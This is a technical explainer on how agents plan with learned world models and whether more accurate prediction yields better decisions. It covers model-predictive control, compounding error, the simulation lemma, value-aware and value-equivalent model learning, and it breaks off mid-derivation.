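# Prediction accuracy and planning in learned world models

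## How an agent plans with a learned model

A world model is a learned function that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change when the agent acts. It takes the current state and a proposed action and outputs the next state, sometimes with a reward. A planner is a search procedure that runs the model on many possible courses of action and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This lets a robot or a game-playing program compare actions before taking any.

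The term "world model" is now used much more broadly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts the consequences of an agent's own actions. In the broad sense, it is any system that generates future states of the world, including a video generator. Planning requires a model in the narrow sense, because a robot can't compare two pushes using a video generator that doesn't take actions as input.

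### A robot pushing a block

Suppose a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a table until it lies on a marked outline. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the block lies, which way it points, and where the pusher is. The robot usually has only a camera image, which is an observation of the state and may omit parts of it. An action is one short movement of the pusher. A reward is a number that scores a step, such as 1 when the block reaches the outline and 0 until then. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

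The return adds up the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the robot does better by getting the block home sooner. As a rule of thumb, an agent with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T looks about T steps ahead, or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

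A value function estimates the return that a policy can expect from a given state. Two states at the same distance from the goal can have different values. When a block is 5 cm from the outline, for example, the state is better if the pusher is behind the block than if it is on the wrong side, because from the wrong side the robot must first go around.

Some agents plan from a picture of the finished scene instead of a reward. The user supplies the picture, and the planner looks for actions that end in a state matching it.

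### What the model predicts

A model can predict the next camera image, pixel by pixel. This makes its mistakes easy to see, but images are slow to generate and most of their content is irrelevant to the push. Murphy points out that a model of limited capacity may lower its training loss more by predicting the background accurately than by tracking a small moving object.

Many designs predict in a latent space. An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns its latent states partly by decoding them back into images, and trains its policy on rollouts of the model.

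A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder. Training minimises the squared distance ‖ẑ − z‖² between the predicted latent state ẑ and the latent state z that the encoder produces from the actual next image. If the encoder turns every image into the same numbers, prediction is perfect but the model is useless, a failure called collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse with a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. LeWorldModel is a small JEPA with 15 million parameters that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels and describes a scene in 192 numbers.

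DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse in another way, by keeping its encoder frozen. The encoder is DINOv2, an image network already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and DINO-WM trains only a predictor on top of it. Its latent state has a separate vector of 384 numbers for each of 196 image patches, which makes it about 390 times as large as LeWorldModel's. Both models learn from recorded trajectories without rewards, so the same trained model can be used with any goal picture from its environment.

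Rewards can also shape the latent state. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is a continuous-control agent whose model learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value jointly, without reconstructing observations. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is not trained to match the next latent state either, and learns only from rewards, values and good moves.

### One step and many steps

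Training commonly compares a one-step model's predictions with recorded data, one transition at a time. The model predicts the next state from the true current state, and the loss measures the prediction's error. The model then receives the true next state as input, a practice called teacher forcing. A planner has no true future states, so it feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input for the second.

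How fast the error grows depends on two quantities. Let ε be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the real dynamics stretch the gap between two nearby states. The error e after h steps then satisfies

e(h) ≤ L · e(h−1) + ε, and so e(h) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

If ε is 1 millimetre and the rollout is 25 steps, the bound stays below 2 millimetres with L = 0.5 and reaches 25 millimetres with L = 1. With L = 1.2 it reaches 47 centimetres, which is too large to be useful on a tabletop. L probably moves between these ranges as a block is pushed. Small errors stay small while the pusher sits squarely against a flat side, but near a corner, a difference of a millimetre determines whether the block turns left, turns right or stays where it is.

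Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, proposed a model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence at once, so it never takes its own predictions as input. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how error grows when a model does take its own predictions as input. They trained networks on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level. In systems close to instability it grew quickly, and in unstable systems it diverged too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected long-range error more than any choice in training the network, so a planning horizon that works in one task may be too long for another.

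The bound assumes that ε holds at every state the rollout passes through, including predicted states that no one ever recorded. An ε measured on past trajectories is not guaranteed to hold at those unrecorded states.

### Three uses of a model

An agent can use its model ahead of time to train a policy (background planning) or at the moment of acting to search (decision-time planning). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes these terms from Sutton and Barto's textbook.

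Training in imagination is a form of background planning. The policy trains on rollouts from the model, and once it is good enough, it acts directly, without search. Dreamer works this way. Murphy describes Dreamer 4, whose model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play before the policy trained entirely inside it. The policy can learn behaviour that earns reward only because the model is wrong, a problem called model exploitation.

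Tree search is a decision-time method that suits problems with few possible actions. If the robot could push in just four directions, five pushes would give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and a computer could try them all. Twenty-five pushes would give about 10¹⁵, too many to try. Tree search therefore grows the tree unevenly, using most of its model calls on branches that have looked good so far. MuZero chooses its moves with this kind of search.

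Model-predictive control (MPC) is the usual choice when actions are continuous, such as a pusher's movements. The agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out some or all of it, observes the result and plans again. Like tree search, MPC can switch to a new goal without retraining and can make use of extra computing time. However, the model's errors can affect every decision, because the agent relies on the model each time it plans.

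### Model-predictive control, step by step

MPC with a latent world model often uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search for the action sequence. The settings below are those Maes and colleagues used for LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task.

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sequence covers 25 steps in the environment. The model handles actions in blocks of five, so a 25-step plan takes only five predictions.
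3. Roll out all 300 sequences in the model.
4. Give each sequence a goal cost, the squared distance between its final predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost. Compute the mean and variance of each action across those 30, and make them the new sampling distribution.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the new distribution, up to 30 times.
7. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new camera image and start again.

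If most of the 30 sequences kept from the first round begin with a push to the right, the mean of the first action might move from 0 to 0.8 and its standard deviation might shrink from 1 to 0.4. The first actions in the next 300 samples would then cluster around a firm push to the right. To produce one plan, the planner tries up to 9,000 sequences and calls the predictor up to 45,000 times. LeWorldModel completes this search in under a second. Zhou and colleagues reported that DINO-WM took 53 seconds for a much smaller search, with 100 samples and 10 rounds.

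CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan. Maes and colleagues note that it can settle on a local optimum and that it struggles as the number of action variables grows. The pusher moves in a plane, so each action is two numbers, and a 25-step plan already requires searching over 50 variables.

Systems also differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. LeWorldModel executes all 25 steps before taking a new observation, while TD-MPC2 executes only the first action and then replans, using the old plan shifted by one step as its starting guess. Zhou and colleagues compared executing a single CEM plan without new observations to replanning during execution. Replanning raised success from 74% to 96% in a task that requires passing through a door, from 80% to 98% in a maze, and from 86% to 90% in block pushing. A new observation removes the error accumulated during a rollout, which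 is the standard argument for MPC, though some of the gain may come from having a second try.

The goal cost in step 4 depends only on where the plan ends. TD-MPC2 instead sums the predicted discounted rewards along the rollout and adds its value estimate for the last state, so a short plan's score can also reflect the rewards expected after it ends. In the block example, such a score could favour moving the pusher around to the correct side, even though that move brings the block no nearer the outline.

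### Prediction error and success

Researchers judge these systems by prediction error and closed-loop success. They can compute prediction error from recorded trajectories alone, by running the model on them and comparing its outputs with what happened. To measure closed-loop success, they need the environment itself. They give the agent a start and a goal, let it plan, act and replan, and count how often it reaches the goal.

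*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) explains why lower prediction error might not mean better planning. Researchers usually measure prediction error over a single step, starting from the true latent state, on trajectories like those in the training data. A planner feeds each prediction into the next, so only the first starts from the true latent state, and the action sequences it tries may be unlike any in the data. Each JEPA also learns its own latent space, so an error of 0.5 in one model is not comparable to an error of 0.5 in another.

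Yu and colleagues add a distinction between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen under a different action. Imagine a data file in which every demonstrator pushes the block towards the outline. A model that always predicts "the block moves towards the outline", whatever the action, would score well on that file. It would also rate every push as equally good, and a planner could do nothing with it. (The same authors apply "closed-loop" to a policy acting on the model's own generated observations. In the sense used for success rates, the agent acts in the environment.)

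Success rates are noisy. A common test runs 50 episodes, and Cheung and He estimate that a single test of that size cannot detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of simulated tasks. PushT is the block-pushing task from the running example, seen from above in two dimensions. In TwoRoom, a dot must go through a single door to reach a target in the next room; Zhou and colleagues call their version Wall. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bend into a target pose. In Cube, from the OGBench benchmark suite, a robot arm must pick up a cube and put it down at a target location. Meta-World is a collection of 50 tabletop tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on Meta-World and three other task domains.

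In TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube, Maes and colleagues set the goal as a state 25 steps after the starting state in the same recorded trajectory, and give the agent 50 steps to reach it. A single plan can therefore reach the goal, which makes these tasks easy tests of planning ahead.

### The question and four views

Most model-based reinforcement learning algorithms train a model to predict accurately and then use it to find the most rewarding actions (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). This assumes that a model that predicts better will also lead to better choices. Researchers disagree about how far that is true, and their views fall roughly into four groups.

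There are four views on what makes a learned model useful for planning. The first is that the closer the model is to the environment, the better the agent's decisions. The simulation lemma supports this view by bounding the error in a policy's estimated return when the model's error is small. The second is that a model should be judged by whether it ranks the available actions correctly, which a crude model may do even when a more precise one does not. The third is that planning is limited by how far ahead the planner searches and whether its goal cost measures real progress, rather than by one-step accuracy. The fourth is that learning to predict helps mainly by giving a policy latent states and training experience, and that searching with the model at decision time adds comparatively little.

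## The view that more accurate models give better decisions

If the robot's model is wrong about which way the block will turn, the robot will sometimes pick the wrong push, and a better model should correct some of those mistakes. The simulation lemma, a theorem from 2002, limits how far a policy's estimated value can be from its true value when the model's errors are small. That in turn limits how much value an agent can lose by planning with the model.

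### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the simulation lemma for environments with a finite number of states. They needed it for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and estimates transition probabilities by counting observed transitions. Their version requires every estimated probability to be close to the true one, and this requirement becomes stricter as the number of states grows. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a later version that measures the error over all possible next states at once.

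The error measure d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. Suppose a push near the corner turns the block left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the model predicts 69% and 31%. Then d = ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, which means the model has shifted one percentage point of probability from left to right.

Let d be the largest such error over all states and actions. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them exactly right. For any policy and any starting state, the value V in the environment and the value V̂ in the model then satisfy

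|V − V̂| ≤ γd / (1 − γ)².

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Let P be the true transition probabilities under the policy and P̂ the model's:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other, and rearranging, gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

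The sum containing P − P̂ is the error from mispredicting the next step. Values run from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share d of the probability changes the average by at most d/(1 − γ). The other sum averages the value errors at the next state, so it can't exceed E, the largest value error at any state. Therefore E ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives the lemma.

The term 1/(1 − γ), the agent's approximate horizon, appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to be wrong and makes each error affect more future reward. When γ is close to 1, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

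### From values to choices

An agent needs to choose a good policy, which is a different problem from estimating the value of a given one. Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π̂ the best policy in the model. If the model misjudges every policy's value by at most E, then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + E ≤ V̂(π̂) + E ≤ V(π̂) + 2E.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest value in the model. The agent therefore loses at most twice the value error, E. The factor is two because the model's estimate can be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks, each by up to E. Suppose E is 0.83 and two plans have true values of 8.0 and 6.4. The model's estimates could be 7.2 for the better plan and 7.23 for the worse one. The agent would then choose the worse plan and lose 1.6, just under the limit of 1.66.

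This argument assumes that the planner finds the plan with the highest predicted value, which the cross-entropy method may fail to do. If it returns a plan whose predicted value is η lower, the loss can be as large as 2E + η, so the planner can make bad decisions even with a perfect model.

### A tighter bound

Over long horizons, the classic bound can exceed the largest possible error. At γ = 0.99 the return can't be more than 100, yet an error of d = 0.02 gives a bound of 198. Lobel and Parr traced the problem to how the proof adds up errors. With d = 0.01, the proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and then continues to rise.

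Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability that the true and predicted state distributions have in common. At least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − d)ᵗ remains after t steps. With d = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 steps. The overlapping part earns the same reward in the model as in the environment, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

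|V − V̂| ≤ Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − d)ᵗ] = γd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))).

| γ | d | Largest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 990 | 91 |

The two bounds nearly agree when the error is small compared with 1 − γ, and they separate quickly after that.

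No smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions, because a simple example reaches this one. Take an environment with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward. An agent that starts in the rewarding state stays there forever, so at γ = 0.99 its value is 100. Now suppose the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to the other state. The value in the model is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, because the false transition cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. If instead the real environment has this transition and the model leaves it out, the model predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 50.

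For planning, the bound has to be doubled. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent is sure to lose no more than about 1.7 out of 10, which is a useful guarantee. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 99.5 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee at all. (Lobel and Parr's example proves that the bound on one policy's value is tight. It doesn't prove the same for the doubled bound.)

### Adding noise to a perfect model

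A bound limits the damage model error can do, but it doesn't show that the damage happens in practice. A direct test would change the model's accuracy and hold everything else fixed. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports such a test on CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller moves a cart left and right to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it.

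The planner used the simulator's own equations as its model, so at first it had no prediction error. Random noise was then added to each predicted step, at 15 levels from zero to half of a fixed scale for each state variable. The planner used a simple form of model predictive control (MPC). For each decision, it compared 50 random action sequences and executed only the first action of the best one. Each episode lasted 500 steps, and there were three runs per noise level.

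Reward fell as the predictions got worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured prediction quality with a score they call latent rollout consistency, which compares predicted and actual states after 30 steps. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. The result was the same when they passed the state through a fixed, reversible, nonlinear transformation and had the planner work in the transformed coordinates. Since the planner, the goal cost and the environment stayed the same throughout, the added error must have caused the drop in reward. Comparisons between separately trained models rarely support that conclusion, because the models usually differ in other ways.

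Another condition kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, which supplies the planner's estimate of the current state. The 30-step score collapsed, but reward could remain high, probably because a long rollout magnifies a small error in the starting state, while the planner executes only one action before it gets a new state estimate. A poor rollout score therefore doesn't always mean poor control. The experiment used fresh random noise, whereas a learned model tends to repeat the same error in the same situation, so the size of the drop on CartPole may not carry over to learned errors.

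Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested learned models. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses its value function to estimate later rewards. They removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, using a small extra network to translate predicted latent states into physical ones. On CartPole and on Pendulum, a similar task without the cart, versions trained on the simulator's state variables still scored about 900 out of a maximum of about 1,000. Versions trained on camera images, whose rollouts were much less accurate, scored only about 400 on CartPole and 550 on Pendulum. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough, and both versions scored well. In planning without a value function, accuracy seems to matter more for tasks that depend on longer rollouts.

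### Goals that nobody chose in advance

The error d in the simulation lemma depends only on the transitions. If d is small, the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including those not considered during training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also point out in *General agents contain world models* that an accurate model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective without new data from the environment.

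A model built for one task may lack what another task needs. Suppose a designer wants a block at a certain place, facing any direction. A model that ignores the block's orientation might be good enough until a user asks for the block to face the other way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) would allow such a model, since it requires only the properties relevant to the model's intended purpose. This standard is reasonable when the purpose is known. But if the agent has to do whatever users ask, it is hard to know which properties can be left out, so general accuracy is the safer aim.

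Value functions can also leave an environment's transitions undetermined. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with one goal, where a square's value depends only on its distance in steps from the goal. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values don't determine which of them a move leads to. Training on more goals removes such ambiguities. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite environment without randomness, exact values for a single goal with generic rewards are enough to identify the transitions. With randomness, their guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states.

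They also built a method for recovering a model from an agent's values. It searches for the transitions under which those values are most consistent with each other. They applied it to Reacher agents that had trained on only four goals, all of them about position, and then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were close to optimal even on goals about how fast the joints should turn, which the original agents had never faced. The agents had learned dynamics that were useful well beyond their own tasks. (Agents that performed better also had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.)

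### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Their theorem has four main conditions.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
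- The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach A, then reach B", or a choice between several such sequences. The maximum length n must be greater than 1.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

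√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In this method, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose we want the probability that a certain push turns the block left. We might give the agent the goal "either start with action a, and then have the push turn the block left at most 40 times in 100 tries, or start with action b, and then have it turn left more than 40 times". The agent's first action commits it to one of the two bets. We repeat this with different thresholds to find where the agent's preferred bet changes. If it changes at about 30, the probability is about 0.3.

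The guarantee is weak for short goals and strengthens slowly as goals get longer. With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.11 for a sequence of n = 50 subgoals and 0.024 for n = 1,000. Lowering the limit to 0.01 requires about 5,600 subgoals. The guarantee is even weaker for rare events. For a probability of 0.01 and n = 50, the error limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned that such an event is possible.

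Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the requirement of success on every goal. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The requirement may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

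They also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. An agent has to learn how the environment works only when it must act well over several steps.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. Cifuentes also explains why two features of the goals in the proof make this extension less surprising. First, the goals have no deadline, so after the first choice an agent can wander at random and still have the best possible chance of success. The result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long. Second, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without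 being able to tell. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

The condition that every goal has a bounded failure rate has drawn criticism too. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any suboptimal deterministic agent that acts on the current state alone, and any δ below 1, some sufficiently long goal breaks the condition. This undercuts the idea that an imperfect agent could satisfy the condition for ever longer goals and so reveal an ever more accurate model. It doesn't refute the theorem for a fixed n, and Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small set of goals.

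Lu and colleagues prefer guarantees for individual transitions. If an agent does well on goals that depend on one particular transition, its policy gives an accurate estimate of that transition, even though the rest of its implied model may be wrong. They argue that success often depends on a few critical steps. An agent shopping online has to log in, select the right item and submit the checkout form, but errors about pages it never visits may not matter.

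The theorem supports the view that accuracy improves decisions, but only indirectly. It links broad competence to knowledge of the environment, and it applies equally to agents that never run a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model can be recovered from the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### How far the guarantees reach

Total variation is a harsh measure for robots. Suppose the block is certain to stop at one point and the model predicts a point a millimetre away. The two distributions share no probability, so d = 1, the same as if the model had put the block on the other side of the table. Neither form of the simulation lemma then gives a useful limit. Bounds based on distance, such as the earlier one with the factor L, penalize near misses less when L is small.

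The lemma also assumes that the error is small at every state and action, which a low average error on recorded data doesn't ensure. The argument for choosing plans requires accurate values for only two policies, the best one in the environment and the best one in the model. But the best policy in the model isn't known until the planner finds it, and the search favours policies whose values the model overestimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that even a model with low prediction error can reverse the order of two policies, and derives a horizon within which large reversals can't occur.

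The work in which Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma also gives an algorithm that needs an accurate model of only some states. It models only "known" states, those it has visited often enough to estimate well, and treats all the others as a single state with no exit. If the best policy stays mostly among the known states, the algorithm can use this partial model to find a policy that is nearly as good. Otherwise, it can find a way to reach the unknown states and learn about them. It may never need a complete model.

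The lemma implies that accuracy is sufficient for good decisions, but not that it is necessary. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's CartPole tests, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 878 with a 30-step prediction score of 83% when it received the state variables directly. When it received a single camera image plus the velocities, its prediction score was 5%, but it still earned 865. Its value function and policy appear to have made up for the poor rollouts.

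An exact version of the lemma helps explain why some errors are harmless. Jamieson, in a 2026 lecture on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, writes the value error as

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V,

where Q is the value of taking a given action and then following the policy. The model's error P − P̂ enters only after multiplication by V. An error that moves probability between equally valuable states therefore has no effect, which is the idea behind value equivalence.

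The more accurate of two models can lead to the worse decision. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent must choose between a job that pays 1 per step forever, worth 100, and one that pays 0.8, worth 80. One model has an error of 0.005 because it wrongly includes a 0.5% chance per step that the better job will end and pay nothing from then on. Under this model, that job is worth only 67, so the agent takes the other one and loses 20. A second model has an error of 0.01, but only in predicting which of two equally good states within the better job comes next, so the agent chooses correctly.

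## The view that a model should be judged by how it ranks actions

Suppose a robot can choose among three pushes whose true goal costs are 1, 2 and 3. Model A predicts costs of 6, 7 and 8. Model B predicts 2.1, 1.9 and 3. A's mean squared error is 25 and B's is about 0.4, but a planner using A picks the best push and a planner using B picks the second best. The planner only compares costs, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change its choice. B's errors are smaller, but they reverse the order of the two best pushes.

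If a model should be judged by how it ranks actions, average prediction error is a poor way to compare models. It may also be a wasteful training objective, since a model of limited size will use some of its capacity on details that never affect a choice.

### Training a model to get values right

A model that outputs probabilities usually learns by maximum likelihood, which means that training raises the probability it gives to the next states in the recorded data. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "an overkill" because it takes no account of how the agent will use the model. Many reinforcement learning methods use the model only to compute the average value of the next state. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, penalises errors in that average:

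loss(s, a) = (Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)] V(s′))²

Suppose a push leaves the block in state X, worth 6, 70% of the time and in state Y, worth 4, the other 30%. The average value is 5.4. A model that gives X a probability of 80% and Y 20% predicts an average of 5.6, so its loss, the squared difference, is 0.04. A model that always predicts some other state Z, worth 5.4, has zero loss, even if the push never leads to Z. Maximum likelihood would rank the first model far higher, because the second gives zero probability to every observed outcome.

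The agent doesn't know V when it starts to learn the model, so Farahmand and colleagues choose a set of possible value functions and minimise the loss for the worst one. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later version that uses the agent's current estimate of V and updates the model and the estimate in turn. This is easier to compute, but a bad value estimate can produce a bad model.

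The value-aware loss depends heavily on the chosen set of value functions. In *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) showed that if the set contains every value function that changes by at most some amount C per unit of distance, minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. That distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability times the distance moved. If C is 0.02 per millimetre and the model puts the block one millimetre from where it will certainly stop, the value can be wrong by at most 0.02. Total variation, the measure in the simulation lemma, gives the same prediction the maximum possible error.

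An agent whose model must work for every smooth value function therefore still has to learn the dynamics fairly accurately, though with a more forgiving measure of error. For a smaller set of value functions, the Wasserstein distance gives only an upper limit on the value-aware loss, according to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Narrowing the set is what allows the model to ignore details.

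### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this freedom precise. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, the update by which an agent computes values. For a policy π and any function v of the state, the operator is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where E is the average over actions a from the policy and next states s′ from the environment. Let T̃_π be the same operator with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

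T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

An agent that plans using only those policies and functions would get the same results from the model as from the environment. The model may discard everything else, including which of several states comes next.

The model that always predicts Z meets this condition for V, provided its rewards are right. Adding a function W that equals 1 in X and 0 in Y and Z makes the model and the environment no longer equivalent, because the average W after the push is 0.7 in the environment and 0 in the model. Each added function can rule out more models. When the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains.

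Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the choice narrows. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, matching m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, leaves at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

free dimensions in the transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 1,900 to begin with. Matching 5 policies and 10 functions leaves at most 1,000, and matching 20 functions leaves none.

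Maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. A small network might be able to represent the values exactly but not the full transitions, and likelihood training would then produce a model that gets neither right. In experiments that Wei and colleagues summarise, value-equivalent training beat maximum likelihood on two small grid tasks and CartPole when the researchers restricted the model's capacity. Using more value functions improved the results.

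*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed the condition, so that the model only has to give each policy the same value function as the environment does. Several different models can meet this condition even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. So for a fixed reward, an agent can compare all possible policies correctly without the true model. Grimm and colleagues also argue that MuZero minimises an upper bound on the corresponding loss.

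Value equivalence is still a stricter requirement than correct ranking. Model A in the opening example, which adds 5 to every cost, would not meet it.

### One objective for the model and the policy

The value-aware loss still treats learning the model and improving the policy as separate problems. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both on a single quantity, a lower bound on the return in the real environment. Let p be the probability of a trajectory in the environment, q its probability in the model and R its return, which has to be positive. Then

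log E_p[R] = log E_q[(p/q)R] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)].

The equality reweights the model's trajectories to match the real ones. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Spread over the steps of a trajectory, the bound becomes the discounted sum of a modified reward:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ),

where p and q are now the probabilities of a single transition. The term log(p/q) is negative when a transition is likelier in the model than in reality, so the policy loses reward if it relies on outcomes that the model makes too likely.

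The model that maximises this objective is generally not the most accurate one. Imagine an action that returns 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, for an average of 1.6. With an accurate model, the bound comes to 0.3 × log 3 = 0.33, which guarantees a return of only 1.39. The best model raises the probability of the good outcome to 56%, and the guarantee becomes exactly 1.6. Judged by ordinary rewards, this optimistic model would promise 2.1, but the log(p/q) term removes the excess. (Over many steps the bound uses a further inequality, so it can stay loose.)

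Eysenbach and colleagues saw this optimism in a 10 × 10 grid where random noise knocks the agent into neighbouring squares. In their learned model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal, and the agent learned the task faster than one trained on the correct dynamics. In another grid, the model had to make the same prediction for every square in a 3 × 3 block, which was too coarse to show the obstacles. The log(p/q) penalty kept the policy away from places where the model was wrong. Without the penalty, the policy tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

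Because p is unknown, the method estimates log(p/q) with a classifier network trained to tell real transitions from the model's. On simulated robots the penalty discouraged exploration and made results worse, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. The guarantee does not cover this version. On three locomotion tasks, it performed about as well as MBPO, a standard method that trains a policy on rollouts from a maximum-likelihood model. It outperformed MBPO on all four tasks of a manipulation benchmark. Value-aware model learning did poorly on one of those four.

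### Splitting the error between candidates

Planners that work from a goal image have no value function for the model to match, and choose actions by goal cost alone. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which part of the prediction error affects that choice.

Take K candidates that start from the same state. Let pⱼ be the predicted latent state at the end of candidate j and zⱼ the encoding of what really happens. The error is eⱼ = pⱼ − zⱼ, and its average over the candidates is ē. Writing each error as ē + (eⱼ − ē) and averaging the squares gives

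(1/K) Σ‖eⱼ‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ‖eⱼ − ē‖².

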